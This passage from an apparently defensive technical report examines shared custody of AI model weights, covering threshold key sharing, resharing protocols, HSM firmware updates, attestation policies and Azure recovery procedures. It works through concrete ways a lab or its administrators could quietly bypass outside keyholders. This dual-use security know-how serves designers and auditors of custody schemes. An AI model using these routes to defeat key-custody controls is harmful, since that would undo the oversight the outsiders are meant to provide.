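The problem also grows with every replacement. After the lab has replaced each outsider once, six people outside the lab have at some time held a share, and the lab needs an undeleted share from only one of them. A former keyholder may have stopped thinking about the matter years ago, or may have taken a job at the lab. An outsider who is never replaced could cooperate with the lab just as easily, so this isn't an argument against replacing keyholders. But a resharing shouldn't be counted as removing someone from the arrangement until she has deleted her share, and her word is usually the only evidence that she has.

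Deleting every old share is useless if a machine has kept the key. Shamir's example was a company whose executives sign cheques by putting three magnetic cards into a device, which builds the signature key, signs, and destroys the key. Shamir observed that the device contains no secret and so needs no protection against inspection. It must still be protected against alteration, because a modified device could store the key the first time three executives used it, and its owner could then ignore every refresh and replacement. The keyholders can avoid this by each doing part of the decryption separately, but that protects only the wrapping key.

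### How a dealer can lower the quorum in secret

Suppose the dealer in the example used the straight line 7 + 5x instead of the required curve with an x² term. The five shares are then 12, 17, 22, 27 and 1, which look as random as any others. A rehearsal with the three outsiders still recovers the key, since 36 − 51 + 22 = 7. But two points determine a straight line, so the lab's two employees can recover the key by themselves, although the scheme is supposed to require three keyholders. They compute 5 × 27 − 4 × 1 = 131, which is 7 modulo 31.

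Herzberg and colleagues use a method by the cryptographer Paul Feldman to guard against faulty dealing. The dealer publishes a commitment to each number in the curve's equation, which fixes the number without revealing it. The dealer makes each commitment by raising a public base to the power of the number and keeping the remainder after dividing by a large prime. This is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it with ordinary computers when the numbers are large enough.

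A toy version that fits arithmetic modulo 31 uses powers of 13 modulo 311. For 7 + 5x + 3x² the dealer publishes three commitments:

- 13⁷, which is 224;
- 13⁵, which is 270;
- 13³, which is 20.

Keyholder x then checks that

13^(her share) = 224 × 270^x × 20^(x²), modulo 311.

For keyholder 1, 13¹⁵ and 224 × 270 × 20 both come to 121, so her share lies on the committed curve. She learned this without seeing anyone else's share.

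With the straight line, the coefficient of x² is zero, so the third commitment is 13⁰, or 1, and every keyholder can see that the quorum is wrong. If the dealer publishes 20 anyway, keyholder 1 finds that her share of 12 gives 146 instead of 121, and rejects it. The dealer could still fool her by sending each keyholder a different set of commitments, made to fit only that keyholder's share. The method therefore requires broadcasting the same set to everyone, and outsiders who get the commitments through the lab's servers should compare their copies through another channel.

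The same commitments show whether a refresh has changed the key. The update 4x + 2x² has commitments 1, 260 and 169, and the 1 shows that it adds nothing to the key. Multiplying each old commitment by the matching update commitment gives 224, 225 and 270 for the new curve. The first number is still 224, so the key is the same. Keyholder 1 can check her new share, 21, as before, since 13²¹ and 224 × 225 × 270 both equal 195.

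She should also check that the last commitment of the new curve isn't 1. A 1 would mean that the update included −3x², which cancels the 3x² in the old curve and lowers the quorum to two while leaving the key at 7.

In Feldman's method, the first commitment reveals some information about the key, though not the key itself. This makes no difference in some encryption systems, because the commitment is also the public key, which anyone may use to encrypt. For other cases, Herzberg and colleagues point to Torben Pedersen's variant, in which the commitments reveal nothing about the key, even to someone with unlimited computing power.

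### Creating a key without a dealer

Commitments show that the shares fit together. They don't show what else the dealer did, and a dealer who knows the curve has several ways to help the lab:

- It can calculate a sixth point, f(6) = 21, and give it to an employee. Shamir presents the ability to add shares without disturbing the others as an advantage, and it is one when somebody joins. But the five existing shares and all three commitments stay the same, so the outsiders can't see that the lab now has three.
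- It can tell the employees that the coefficient of x² is 3. They subtract that term from their shares and are left with a straight line, which two people can solve.
- It can simply remember the 7.

Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each keyholder picks her own random curve, sends every other keyholder one point on it, and publishes commitments. Each then adds up the points she has received, and the total is her share. This resembles a refresh, except that each curve starts from a random number instead of zero. The key is the sum of the five starting numbers, and nobody ever calculates it. If the numbers were 4, 9, 30, 12 and 14, the key would be 69, or 7 modulo 31. The two employees would know only the 12 and the 14. The three outsiders' numbers could add up to anything, so as far as the employees can tell, the key could be any of the 31 possible values.

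The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a threshold scheme as one in which several parties carry out an operation such as decryption or key generation while the secret key "is or becomes" shared among them. A lab that generates the key normally and splits it afterwards can't offer the same assurance, however carefully it runs the key ceremony, because the whole key exists in one place before the split.

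The gain applies only to the wrapping key. The lab's machine still creates the data key when it encrypts the weights, and it could keep a copy. The wrapping key's shares and commitments would not reveal that copy.

### Moving a key to new keyholders

The simplest way to replace a keyholder is for her to give her share to her successor. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) shows how this fails in a scheme meant to withstand two corrupted holders. An attacker who controls holders 1 and 2 in the old group and holders 2 and 3 in the new one stays within the limit each time, but he has seen shares 1, 2 and 3, which are enough to reconstruct the key. In the lab's case, two outsiders, the departed keyholder and her successor, would know the same share, and the lab would need only one of them to reveal it.

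Another simple method is to rebuild the key on one computer and split it again, but this gives that computer the key. Desmedt and Jajodia's protocol avoids both problems. Each member of an old quorum splits her share among the new holders, as if the share were itself a secret. Each new holder then combines the pieces she receives into a new share, using the same multipliers that would have recovered the key from the old shares.

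Suppose keyholders 1, 2 and 3 split their old shares of 15, 29 and 18 with the curves 15 + 2x + x², 29 + x + 4x² and 18 + 6x + 2x². The first new holder receives the points at x = 1, which are 18, 3 (34 modulo 31) and 26. She computes her share as 3 × 18 − 3 × 3 + 26 = 71, which is 9 modulo 31. All the new shares lie on 7 + 9x + 24x², so the key is still 7, and nobody computed it during the process. If the old holders had used curves with an x³ term, the new quorum would be four.

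This works only if the old holders split their real shares. Feldman's commitments, applied to each of the small curves, let a new holder check that the pieces she got from keyholder 2 are consistent with one another, but not that they came from keyholder 2's real share, 29. If keyholder 2 correctly split the number 5 instead, the new group would end up with shares of a worthless key.

Wong, Wang and Wing found this gap in 2002 and closed it with one more check, described in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems*. The old holders keep the commitment to the key, 224 in the toy example, and pass it to the new holders. The new holders combine the commitments to the three old shares, using the multipliers 3, −3 and 1 as powers, and check that the result is 224. The paper also proves that when both quorums are three, someone with two old shares and two new ones still can't determine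 the key.

If a check fails, the new holders know that somebody lied but can't tell who, so they have to start again with a different group of old holders. In the worst case, they try every group that contains a liar, which is nine of the ten possible groups of three if two of the five old holders are dishonest. The only group without an employee is the three outsiders, so the outsiders may as well start with that group unless they have a reason not to.

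Wong and colleagues also assume that every new holder is honest. A lab with two employees among the new holders breaks that assumption. The protocol goes ahead only if every new holder reports that the checks succeeded, so one employee can block any replacement by reporting a failure. Gupta and Gopinath (2006) extended the protocol to more realistic conditions in *An extended verifiable secret redistribution protocol for archival systems*, and gave this assumption as an example of what needed changing. Desmedt and Morozov (2015) offered a version in *Parity Check based redistribution of secret shares* whose security doesn't depend on any calculation being hard to reverse.

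*CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a protocol for blockchains, where the holders of a key may change constantly. While a key moves from one group of five holders to another, an attacker might control two holders in each group, or four in total. The protocol therefore raises the number of shares required from three to five during the handover and lowers it again afterwards. It also needs much less communication than earlier protocols, which helps when there are hundreds of holders but makes little difference with five.

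CHURP uses very short commitments that require a trusted setup, so somebody must prepare certain numbers honestly beforehand. The protocol can detect a bad setup, but it is then secure only if fewer than one third of the holders are corrupt. With five keyholders, it would tolerate only one corrupt holder, and the lab already has two. The holders agree on changes to the quorum outside the protocol, so CHURP can put a new quorum into effect but doesn't specify who may approve it.

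| Protocol | What it does | Who must be honest | What else it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herzberg and colleagues | Refreshes shares for the same holders | More than half of the holders in each period | A common clock, a broadcast channel, and managers who install the right programs and public keys |
| Desmedt and Jajodia | Reshares to new holders or a new quorum | The old holders who take part, and enough old holders to erase their shares | Private channels |
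| Wong and colleagues | Reshares with checks on the old holders | A quorum of the old holders and all the new ones | Private channels and reliable broadcast |
| Maram and colleagues | Reshares repeatedly as holders come and go | More than half of each group | A public bulletin board, known public keys and a trusted setup |

The assumption about managers in the first row causes the most trouble for shared custody. Herzberg and colleagues describe it as a minimal level of trust because the managers never see a secret. But these managers correspond to the lab's administrators. Holders send each other pieces encrypted with whatever public key the system lists for the recipient. If an administrator can replace an outsider's key with his own, he receives her share.

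The protocol's repair function carries the same risk. When a holder has lost her share, the others can jointly recalculate it for her without learning it themselves. An administrator with the authority to report the outsider's device as broken and register a new one could have her share sent to the new one. The repair requires messages from the other holders, so it would leave a trace, and the outsider could tell them that her device was working all along, but only if somebody told her about the repair.

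Herzberg and colleagues offer a partial defence against the theft of communication keys. In every period, each holder replaces her keys and signs the new public key with the old private one. If a thief uses her old private key to announce a false replacement, everyone sees two conflicting announcements with her signature. This exposes the theft, unless the administrators control which announcements reach the other holders.

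Engineers who change the details of a published protocol also need to recheck its security proof, which may no longer apply. *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Nikov, Nikova and Preneel, 2007) presents two types of attack on refreshing with zero-valued curves when the attacker has unlimited computing power. It also concludes that neither this technique nor resharing, as described in the paper, is secure against an attacker who moves from holder to holder. Herzberg and colleagues proved their result only for attackers with limited computing power, so these attacks don't necessarily invalidate it.

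Ready-made software is scarce. *CHURP*'s developers describe their published code as an academic research prototype that is not meant for deployment. The blockchain platform Oasis has a proposal to add CHURP to its key managers, on the grounds that an attacker who compromises just one of them could currently learn past secrets.

A lab can't yet point to a NIST standard for resharing a key, so for now the outsiders would need their own cryptographer to examine whatever the lab proposes. NIST is collecting designs to build a body of reference material. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited public submissions in January 2026, and NIST (2026) divided the process into previews, full packages and analysis. NIST lists key generation as a category both for its own standard methods and for newer ones. According to *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop*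 (2026), a post on the agency's forum, 23 teams sent 26 write-ups for the first round of previews. The third round, with 24 talks, runs from 30 September to 13 October 2026.

### What to verify before accepting a new share

A keyholder who receives a new share can run most of the checks herself, on equipment the lab doesn't control. She should keep her old share until every check has passed, because a faulty transfer can destroy the key.

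1. She compares the new list of keyholders and the new quorum with the change that the keyholders approved. She also confirms the other outsiders' public keys with them directly, by telephone or in person.
2. She asks the other outsiders to read out the commitments they received. If any copy differs from hers, she stops.
3. She counts the commitments. There should be one for each member of the quorum, so three for a quorum of three, and the last must not be 1. She then checks her own share against them.
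4. After a refresh or a resharing, she checks that the first commitment is the same as before. In a resharing she also checks that the commitments to the old shares combine to give it.
5. If the wrapping key is new, she makes sure that she contributed a random number to it. If somebody else generated the key and sent her a share, she has no way of knowing who has a copy.
6. She takes part in a test decryption with the other two outsiders, using the wrapped data key that the lab actually relies on and a method that never assembles the wrapping key. A share can pass every other check and belong to a key that protects nothing.
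7. She asks what happened to the old wrapped data key and to old copies of the encrypted weights, and who says so.

Once the other new keyholders confirm that their checks also succeeded, she deletes her old share and every copy of it, and asks the other outsiders, including the one who is leaving, to do the same. Each of them has to trust that the others have done so.

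## Can an update to firmware or server code undo the quorum?

An outside keyholder who has checked her share and the list of keyholders still depends on software that the lab's engineers can replace. In an approval-rule design, the hardware security module (HSM) runs a built-in program, its firmware, which checks that three of the five keyholders have approved before it uses the wrapping key. New firmware could require only two approvals or skip the check, while the configuration still showed five keyholders and a quorum of three.

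Anyone who can get new code onto the HSM therefore has more power over the wrapping key than any keyholder. How easily the lab could use that power depends on who signs the code and whether the key is still in the device when the new code starts.

Splitting the key makes it harder to take back control through an update, but the devices that store the outsiders' shares also run firmware. If the lab supplies those devices and their updates, one update could make them send their shares to the lab. The outsiders should buy their own devices and get updates directly from the maker.

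### How new firmware reaches an HSM

The details vary by product, but an update usually goes like this:

1. Developers change the source code, and a build system compiles it into a firmware file.
2. Somebody with access to the maker's signing key signs the file.
3. An administrator sends the file to the HSM.
4. The HSM checks the signature against a public key that the maker built in, and rejects the file if the check fails.
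5. The HSM restarts with the new firmware. Depending on the design, its keys are either gone by then or available to the new code.

The signature shows who released the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the code does. The maker might sign harmful code because a manager ordered it, or because an intruder had changed the source code beforehand, as apparently happened at the network equipment company Juniper.

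FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic devices, requires a device that accepts new firmware to authenticate it first, for example by checking a digital signature. Except during initialization, NIST guidance also requires someone to act as crypto officer, the role that manages the device, to load the firmware. At the lab, that would be an administrator. These rules stop outsiders from installing firmware, but an update signed by the maker and installed by the lab's crypto officer would satisfy them without any keyholder's approval.

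### AWS's HSMs lose their keys when they restart

Companies that want a FIPS certificate publish a description of the device. AWS's *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2024) covers the HSMs behind AWS KMS. These HSMs accept no new firmware while they are operating, but AWS replaces the firmware from time to time. Three AWS policies dated less than three years apart list seven certified versions: three numbered 1.6 in the *FIPS 140-2 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2022), three numbered 1.7 in the *FIPS 140-2 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2023), and version 1.8.104 in the 2024 document.

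The 2024 document's chapters on firmware and the device's life cycle don't explain how AWS installs a new version. In an older blog post, AWS says that updates require several people and that "an independent group within AWS" reviews them, though that group still works for AWS.

When an HSM starts, it checks its firmware against an error-detection code, a number calculated from the firmware file. If the firmware doesn't match the number, the HSM erases its keys and stops working. This catches a damaged file, but calculating the number requires no secret, so someone able to install different firmware could install a matching number with it.

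The better protection is that the HSMs keep keys only in memory that goes blank without power. Almeida and colleagues, who proved the security of AWS's method for managing its HSMs, note that each one also creates a new identity whenever it starts. After an update, the other HSMs treat it as a newcomer:

1. The HSM starts the new firmware and generates new identity keys.
2. Operators run a command called Attest to confirm that it has the correct software and to get an authentic copy of its public keys.
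3. A quorum of operators adds it to the list of members, so that it can receive the domain keys.

So the rule for adding members also governs firmware updates. If a lab copied this design and required two outsiders' signatures for new members, its administrators could install any firmware on an HSM, but that HSM would have no keys until two outsiders signed. If the administrators restarted all the HSMs at once, they would erase every working copy of the domain keys, and the lab would need a backup.

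The outsiders would still have to know which firmware an HSM was running before they admitted it. AWS's HSMs report their firmware version to anyone who asks, but altered firmware could report the expected number. Almeida and colleagues define a genuine HSM as one that behaves as specified, so a real AWS device with altered firmware counts as a fake. An outsider who checks only the serial number could vouch in good faith for a device that ignores the quorum.

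AWS runs another service, for card payments, on HSMs that it buys from a manufacturer. According to AWS's *Internal operations*, these HSMs use off-the-shelf firmware. AWS compares each new release with the certified version and tests it before installing it everywhere. If an operator needs unusual access to an HSM to investigate a fault, AWS first takes the HSM out of service, and staff delete its main keys under dual control. AWS reinstalls the standard firmware before the HSM gets its keys again.

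A lab could adopt both practices. If it bought HSMs that accept only the manufacturer's firmware, its leaders would need another company's help to change how the HSMs count approvals. Deleting the keys before maintenance would leave an engineer working on an HSM with no key to misuse.

### Azure's secrets stay available to code with the same signature

Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM* explains how its Managed HSM service for Azure customers is built to recover from failures without the customer's help. Each server has a Marvell HSM adapter divided into isolated partitions for different customers. Microsoft owns the adapters and says this lets it create, resize and delete partitions and make backups that it can't read, but doesn't let it see what customers store in the partitions.

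The login details for a partition matter more than ownership of the adapter. Microsoft's service code generates them at random and gives them to nobody, not even the customer. This code runs in an Intel SGX enclave, an area of memory that the processor shields from the rest of the server and its administrators. The code also enforces the customer's rules about who may use each key, so the customer's control over the keys depends on who can change the code.

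The enclave saves its secrets to disk, encrypted with a key derived from both the processor and the identity of the code's signer. Code with the same signer can read them again on the same processor. If a server fails, Microsoft's software starts a replacement elsewhere. A surviving enclave uses a report signed by the new server's hardware to check that the replacement's code has the same signer, then sends it the secrets. The customer doesn't have to do anything.

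Microsoft concludes that its staff can't override a customer's decisions or read the customer's keys. This is credible for a lone technician or for another Azure team, which can't use the signing key, but the Managed HSM team controls that key. If the team signed a version that ignored a customer's rules, that version would pass the signature checks Microsoft describes. A stricter check is possible because the hardware's report also identifies the exact code.

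Nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that the company has misused the signing key, and it would risk losing customers if it did. But at a lab with the same design, the team that holds the signing key would report to the leaders the quorum is supposed to restrain.

### What a FIPS certificate leaves out

AWS (2025) announced that its KMS HSMs had reached Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the second highest of four levels. AWS says that nobody, including its own employees, can retrieve a customer's unencrypted keys from them. But a lab would have sole control if it could get the HSM to use the wrapping key without the outsiders' approval, even if it couldn't retrieve the key.

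The certificate doesn't establish that anyone's approval is necessary. The number of signatures a command requires is a setting, and a rule requiring one operator is as acceptable as one requiring five. The certificate also doesn't cover who employs the operators. According to AWS, someone guessing at random has a 2⁻¹¹² chance of producing a valid operator's signature. AWS's document lists resistance to "non-invasive" attacks, which don't involve opening the device, as not applicable because the HSM has no defences against them.

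A certificate also applies only to particular hardware and firmware versions. If someone finds a serious flaw, the lab may have to choose between certified firmware with the flaw and repaired firmware that testers haven't examined yet. An outsider who requires certified firmware could keep the lab on the flawed version until the repaired one is certified.

### How attestation ties the key to particular code

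Attestation lets a key service check the code on a machine before giving it a key. The check relies on a measurement, a short fingerprint of the code, typically 256 bits long. Changing a single character of the program gives a completely different measurement, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second program with the same measurement.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* applies this to a company that wants to run its model on another organization's servers. With some detail added about how the hardware works, the steps are:

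1. The model's owner builds and signs an image, a single file containing the software that will run in a protected virtual machine. It encrypts the weights and writes a policy that specifies the acceptable measurements.
2. The organization that owns the servers starts the image, and the hardware measures the code as it loads.
3. A verifier, which is a program that checks the evidence, sends the machine a nonce, a random number for use only once.
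4. The main processor and the accelerator produce signed reports that contain the measurements and are tied to the nonce.
5. The verifier checks the signatures and the nonce and compares the measurements with the policy. The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
6. If everything matches, the key service sends the key to the virtual machine over a secure channel. The machine then decrypts the weights in protected memory.

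If an engineer adds a few lines of code to the image to copy the weights, the image's measurement changes and the machine doesn't get the key. *Required Capabilities*, NVIDIA's guide to what such a system must do, says the system should withhold the key whenever the evidence, reference values or policy don't match. These are a vendor's descriptions of how the system should work, not results from tests against an attacker.

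In NVIDIA's arrangement, the model's owner writes the policy because it doesn't trust the organization that runs the servers. Under shared custody, the lab owns the model, and the lab is the party that the outsiders want to restrain. If the lab followed NVIDIA's instructions exactly, it would decide which programs could receive the key.

### Every legitimate update changes the policy

A security patch changes the measurement of the program it repairs, so the policy will reject the patched program until somebody adds the new measurement. If a lab updates its software image every month, and its server firmware and accelerator firmware every quarter, it will need 20 legitimate policy changes a year.

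If administrators can make these changes alone, they can also add the measurement of a program that copies the weights. The hardware would correctly report that this program was running, the verifier would find its measurement on the list, and the key service would release the key, all without any failure in the cryptography. Whoever controls the policy therefore effectively controls the key. The administrators could remove the entry afterwards, just as they could restore a lowered quorum.

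A policy can avoid frequent changes by accepting any code with a particular signature, but then the person with the signing key has the same power.

| What the policy accepts | Who can give new code access to the key | What an outsider could find afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Any code signed with the lab's key | Whoever can use the signing key | An unfamiliar measurement in the record of key releases; the policy is the same |
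| Measurements on a list that administrators edit | The administrators | An entry added to the list, if an earlier copy survives |
| Measurements on a list that two outsiders must sign | The lab together with two outsiders | A signed change, of which the outsiders can keep copies |

The arrangement in the last row works only if the verifier and the key service follow the list. Both are programs, so administrators who can update them can make them ignore the list. In a split-key design, each outsider can avoid this by running her own verifier, with her own list of measurements, on her own equipment. She helps with a decryption only if the machine's report matches her list. The lab can't change her policy by rewriting its own, but it still needs only one outsider to accept the new program.

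The outsiders also have to delete old entries from the approved list. Suppose version 8 of the loading program fixes a flaw in version 7 that lets users copy weights. If both versions remain on the list, an administrator can start version 7 again and use the flaw. The lab will need both for a few days while it moves its machines to version 8, so the outsiders could approve each measurement with an expiry date.

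With 20 changes a year, some approvals will become routine. If each of the three outsiders carefully examines a quarter of the updates, chosen at random and independently, the chance that none of them examines a given update is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.42. They would do better to divide the updates so that at least one of them examines each.

### What reproducible builds add

An outsider asked to approve a program's measurement sees a string of 64 letters and digits and can't tell from it what the program does. The lab can show her source code, but it could have compiled the program from different code.

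A reproducible build lets her check, because the same source code and tools always produce exactly the same file. Without one, compiling the same code twice can produce slightly different files, because the tools may insert the time, folder names or other details of the computer. Once developers have removed these differences, the outsider can compile the code on her own computer, calculate the measurement, and compare it with the one the lab wants her to approve. If they match, she knows that the program came from the source code she has. This would expose a lab engineer who changed the program during compilation, as long as her own tools were sound. If the lab also put each measurement in a public log, people other than the keyholders could make the same comparison.

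She still has to find out whether the source code is safe. Someone has to read the changes, and a skilled programmer can disguise a harmful change as an ordinary mistake. Chip makers may also supply firmware without its source code, so she may have to rely on their signatures for those parts.

Access to the code could be a bigger obstacle than the technical work. The software that runs a frontier model may contain some of the lab's most valuable secrets, and the lab may not want to show it to three outsiders every month. The lab could let them read the code on its premises, but then they would be compiling it on the lab's computers. A better compromise is to handle the keys in a small, rarely changed program that the outsiders could take away and compile themselves. That would protect the keys, but the outsiders still wouldn't examine the larger program that works with the decrypted weights.

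### The weights while the model is running

Attestation shows what code a machine has loaded. Once the key service releases the key, the approved program has the weights in memory, and accelerators normally compute on them unencrypted. In their draft security standard for AI labs, Thiergart and colleagues list training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internal workings as tasks that need direct access to the weights. They would confine these tasks to "weight enclaves", isolated parts of the lab's network that contain as little software as possible and run only signed code that has passed testing.

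Even this wouldn't guarantee that the weights stayed inside. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", in which someone gets data out by combining operations that are each permitted. A program that moves data between two areas of memory and a program that exports results may each be harmless alone, but together they could export the weights. They say current products have no mechanism to prevent this. An outsider who approves programs one at a time could approve each one correctly and still let the weights out.

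They see promise in Ascend-CC, a research design in which the accelerator's firmware verifies the sequence of tasks as well as the code. Another approach is to allow only larger, combined programs that reviewers have verified can't export data, whether they run separately or together. This needs no help from chip makers, but it could complicate the lab's own work.

The draft also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave, in case every other protection fails. At an illustrative one megabit per second, the 60 gigabytes of Qwen3-32B would take about five and a half days to copy, and a two-terabyte model about 185 days. The limit is a strong defence against a thief, who has to get the weights out of the building, but it doesn't stop the lab's leaders from using the model where it is.

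For that, the outsiders' approval would have to expire. The approved program could erase its data key and the decrypted weights after a week unless a quorum renewed the approval. Each renewal would give the outsiders a chance to refuse, but if they were unreachable, the lab's service would stop. The expiry would also depend on the program and its clock, so the outsiders would have to review both.

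Training is the hardest stage to control. A lab could extend attestation to training by running it in protected memory, with a program that encrypts the weights whenever it saves them. The outsiders would then have some evidence that the lab had never stored an unencrypted copy. But researchers change training code constantly, so requiring outsiders to approve each version would slow the researchers down much more than a rule about the finished model would.

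### The lab or its host can open the machines

Thiergart and colleagues reported that vendors leave physical attacks out of their threat models. An ordinary cloud customer can accept this because the cloud company has locked doors and guards, and no obvious reason to attack its own machines. In shared custody, the party that runs the building may be the one trying to regain control, and its engineers can work on a machine for months without a guard stopping them.

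Researchers have recently shown that people with physical access to a server can defeat the protections of some widely used commercial enclaves. The damage could extend beyond that server, because anyone who obtained the secret that a processor uses to sign its reports could sign false reports about what code is running, and an outsider's verifier would approve the release. Microsoft's statement that its staff can't get at customers' keys "even with physical access" should therefore count as a vendor's claim.

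An independent review can show whether a system's design is sound, but not whether a particular machine matches the design or whether a later update has changed it. In Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, AWS reports that it hired the security company NCC Group to examine Nitro, the system that runs its cloud servers, and that NCC Group found "no gaps" in the design that would undermine AWS's claim that its employees can't reach customers' data. A lab's outsiders could ask for a similar review.

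HSMs have more physical protection than ordinary servers. The ones in AWS KMS have a hard metal case with no removable cover, and they shut down if the temperature or voltage goes outside set limits. AWS recommends inspecting the case for dents, drilling or prying whenever an HSM restarts unexpectedly or stops responding. At a lab, an administrator would normally do this, so the outsiders can rely on the inspection only if one of them, or someone they trust, also examines the case.

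AWS's payment service keeps its HSMs under dual control from the factory until they are destroyed. Their racks have card-operated locks, door alarms and cameras, and remain under dual control while open. A lab could require one of the people present to represent an outsider. The outsiders could also keep the HSMs in their own building, since a few devices take up little space.

Neither solution works well for accelerators. A frontier model may run on thousands of them, and parts fail regularly. An outsider's representative would have to attend every repair. Moving the HSMs to another building protects the wrapping key but leaves the decrypted weights in the lab's racks.

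### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues' list of priorities includes a secure weight module, which would be specialized, tamper-resistant hardware that protects weights from theft or misuse. It could protect the weights the way an HSM protects a key. If the weights were unencrypted only inside the module, and it erased them when someone tried to open it, owning the rack would no longer be enough to read them.

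The module would also have an HSM's weaknesses. Somebody would have to sign its firmware updates. If the lab signed them, the module would keep out thieves and data-centre staff but not the lab's leaders. If only the manufacturer signed them, it could hand control to the lab with one update. Tamper resistance also doesn't settle who would hold and rotate the module's keys, or who could approve a replacement when a module failed. If the lab's administrators did all of this, they could enrol a new module with different rules and move the weights to it.

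A module suited to shared custody would keep its keys through a firmware update only if both the manufacturer and a quorum that included outsiders had signed the update. Otherwise, it would reject the update or erase its keys before installing it. The same rule would apply to moving weights to another module. The outsiders would need to ask for these features early. Thiergart and colleagues say that security features in accelerators take years to develop, and that labs can influence them only while the vendor is planning the architecture.

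Requiring the outsiders' signature on updates would also let them delay an urgent repair. If they refused a patch for a flaw that thieves were already using, the lab would have to shut down its model or leave it exposed. They could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance on a reviewer who could examine a patch within hours, and by letting the lab stop a module at any time without their approval.

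## Can recovery keys and backups rebuild the system without the keyholders?

Custody systems need backups, and recovery keys to open them, because an HSM can lose the keys it holds. Some HSMs protect their keys by erasing them whenever somebody restarts the device or opens its case. Fires, faulty parts and mistaken deletions can also destroy keys. If the lab lost its last working copy of the wrapping key, nobody could decrypt the stored weights, and the lab might have to train the model again.

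People with enough recovery keys can build a second working system, so they form a second quorum alongside the keyholders who approve decryptions. The recovery quorum is often smaller, and its members may all be lab employees, because companies tend to treat backups as routine work for their own engineers.

Suppose three of the example's five keyholders must approve each decryption on the lab's HSM, but any two of four employees can restore its backup. Two of those employees load the backup onto another HSM. The copy may still require three approvals, but the employees administer it and can change its rules with nobody watching. The lab already has the encrypted weights, so it can then decrypt them without the keyholders.

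Meanwhile, the original HSM keeps working. The outsiders still receive requests and can refuse them, but a refusal has no effect on the copy. A careful outsider might have found the change if the lab had lowered the quorum on the original, but the copy leaves nothing there for her to find.

A copy also doesn't receive later changes to the original. AWS warns users of CloudHSM, its dedicated HSM service, that groups of HSMs cloned from the same backup do not share new users or changed passwords. If the outsiders got the lab to change a stolen password on the original, the copy would still accept the stolen one.

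### How Azure Managed HSM rebuilds a lost device

Each HSM in Microsoft's Managed HSM service has a security domain, an encrypted file with the material needed to rebuild the HSM. This material includes a signing key and a data encryption key unique to the customer. Microsoft says it can't recover the file for a customer who loses it.

The service requires a quorum only for recovery. Any person or program with the right role can use a key without anyone else's approval, so a lab that wanted three keyholders to approve each decryption would have to add that rule in other software.

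To activate the HSM, the customer creates at least three RSA key pairs, gives the service the public key from each pair, and chooses how many private keys recovery will require, up to ten. The HSM then uses Shamir's method to encrypt the security domain so that only a quorum of the private keys can open it.

Microsoft recommends a quorum of at least three, although its example has a quorum of two from four holders: a technical lead, a security architect, a security engineer and an application developer. Microsoft says the holders must be trusted employees, which makes sense for a company protecting its own secrets. A lab that followed this advice would exclude all outsiders from recovery.

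Microsoft describes the rebuilding of a lost HSM roughly as follows:

1. The customer creates a new managed HSM and names its first administrators.
2. The new HSM enters a recovery mode and produces a public key for the transfer.
3. Somebody with a quorum of the private keys decrypts the old security domain and encrypts it again for the new HSM. This can happen on a computer with no network connection.
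4. The customer uploads the result, and both HSMs then have the same security domain.
5. The customer restores the latest full backup of the old HSM onto the new one.

The new HSM gets all the keys and role assignments the old one had at the time of the backup. It has a different name and network address, so the customer has to point its applications to the new HSM.

The procedure is meant for an HSM that no longer exists, but no step requires the original to be gone. Microsoft's *Quickstart* tells customers to keep the security domain file and the private keys for disaster recovery or for creating another managed HSM that can share keys with the first. Making a parallel copy is therefore a supported use of the service, and an engineer would not need to defeat any safeguard to do it.

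Microsoft warns that someone with a compromised security domain could create their own managed HSM and, with access to key backups, start decrypting the customer's data. It tells customers to treat a lost security domain as compromised, which means they have to decrypt everything the old HSM protects and set up a new HSM with a new security domain. A lab would have to encrypt its weights again, but that would not protect old copies of the file.

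Restoring a backup that the lab made before the outsiders joined would also bring back the role assignments from that time. The outsiders should ask the lab to destroy such backups when the shared arrangement begins, though they can't confirm that it has destroyed every copy.

### One administrator can download the security domain again

Only the Managed HSM Administrator role can download or upload the security domain, according to Microsoft's *Local RBAC built-in roles for Managed HSM*. The same role can make and restore full backups. It can't use keys directly, but it can assign roles, including those that allow key use.

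An administrator can also repeat the download later with new public keys and a new quorum. Microsoft offers this to customers who have lost some of the private keys, suspect someone has stolen them, or have a policy of replacing them regularly. Microsoft's reference page for the command, *az keyvault security-domain*, lists the new public keys, the new quorum and a file name as required inputs, and lists no input from the people who hold the current private keys.

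So even if the lab gave one private key to each of its five keyholders and required three for recovery, a single administrator could download the security domain again under his own keys and open it alone. The repeated download doesn't change the security domain, so the five original keys would still open the earlier file. The outside keyholders could rehearse a recovery successfully without knowing that a second set of keys existed.

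This passage on repeated downloads appears in Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China. Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview*, an older text for the worldwide service, doesn't include it, but the worldwide command reference describes the same inputs. A lab could find out whether the worldwide service allows repeated downloads by trying it on a test HSM.

Several other people can become the administrator. Microsoft notes that anyone with the Crypto Officer role can assign themselves the Administrator role. A Global Administrator of Entra, the system that manages the customer's logins, can assign that role without any role in the HSM. Microsoft says it designed this to help customers set up the service and recover from lockouts.

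Microsoft separates permission to manage the HSM as a cloud resource from permission to manage its keys. For example, an administrator of the customer's cloud subscription can delete the HSM but can't give himself access to its keys. This restrains an ordinary engineer but not the lab's leadership, which can give orders to the Global Administrator.

Microsoft's *Secure your Azure Managed HSM deployment* advises customers to give the Administrator role to a group instead of to individuals, so that deleting one account doesn't lock everybody out. Anyone who can add members to that group can then make someone an HSM administrator without changing any role in the HSM. The outsiders would have to watch the group as well as the HSM.

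### What the Azure logs record

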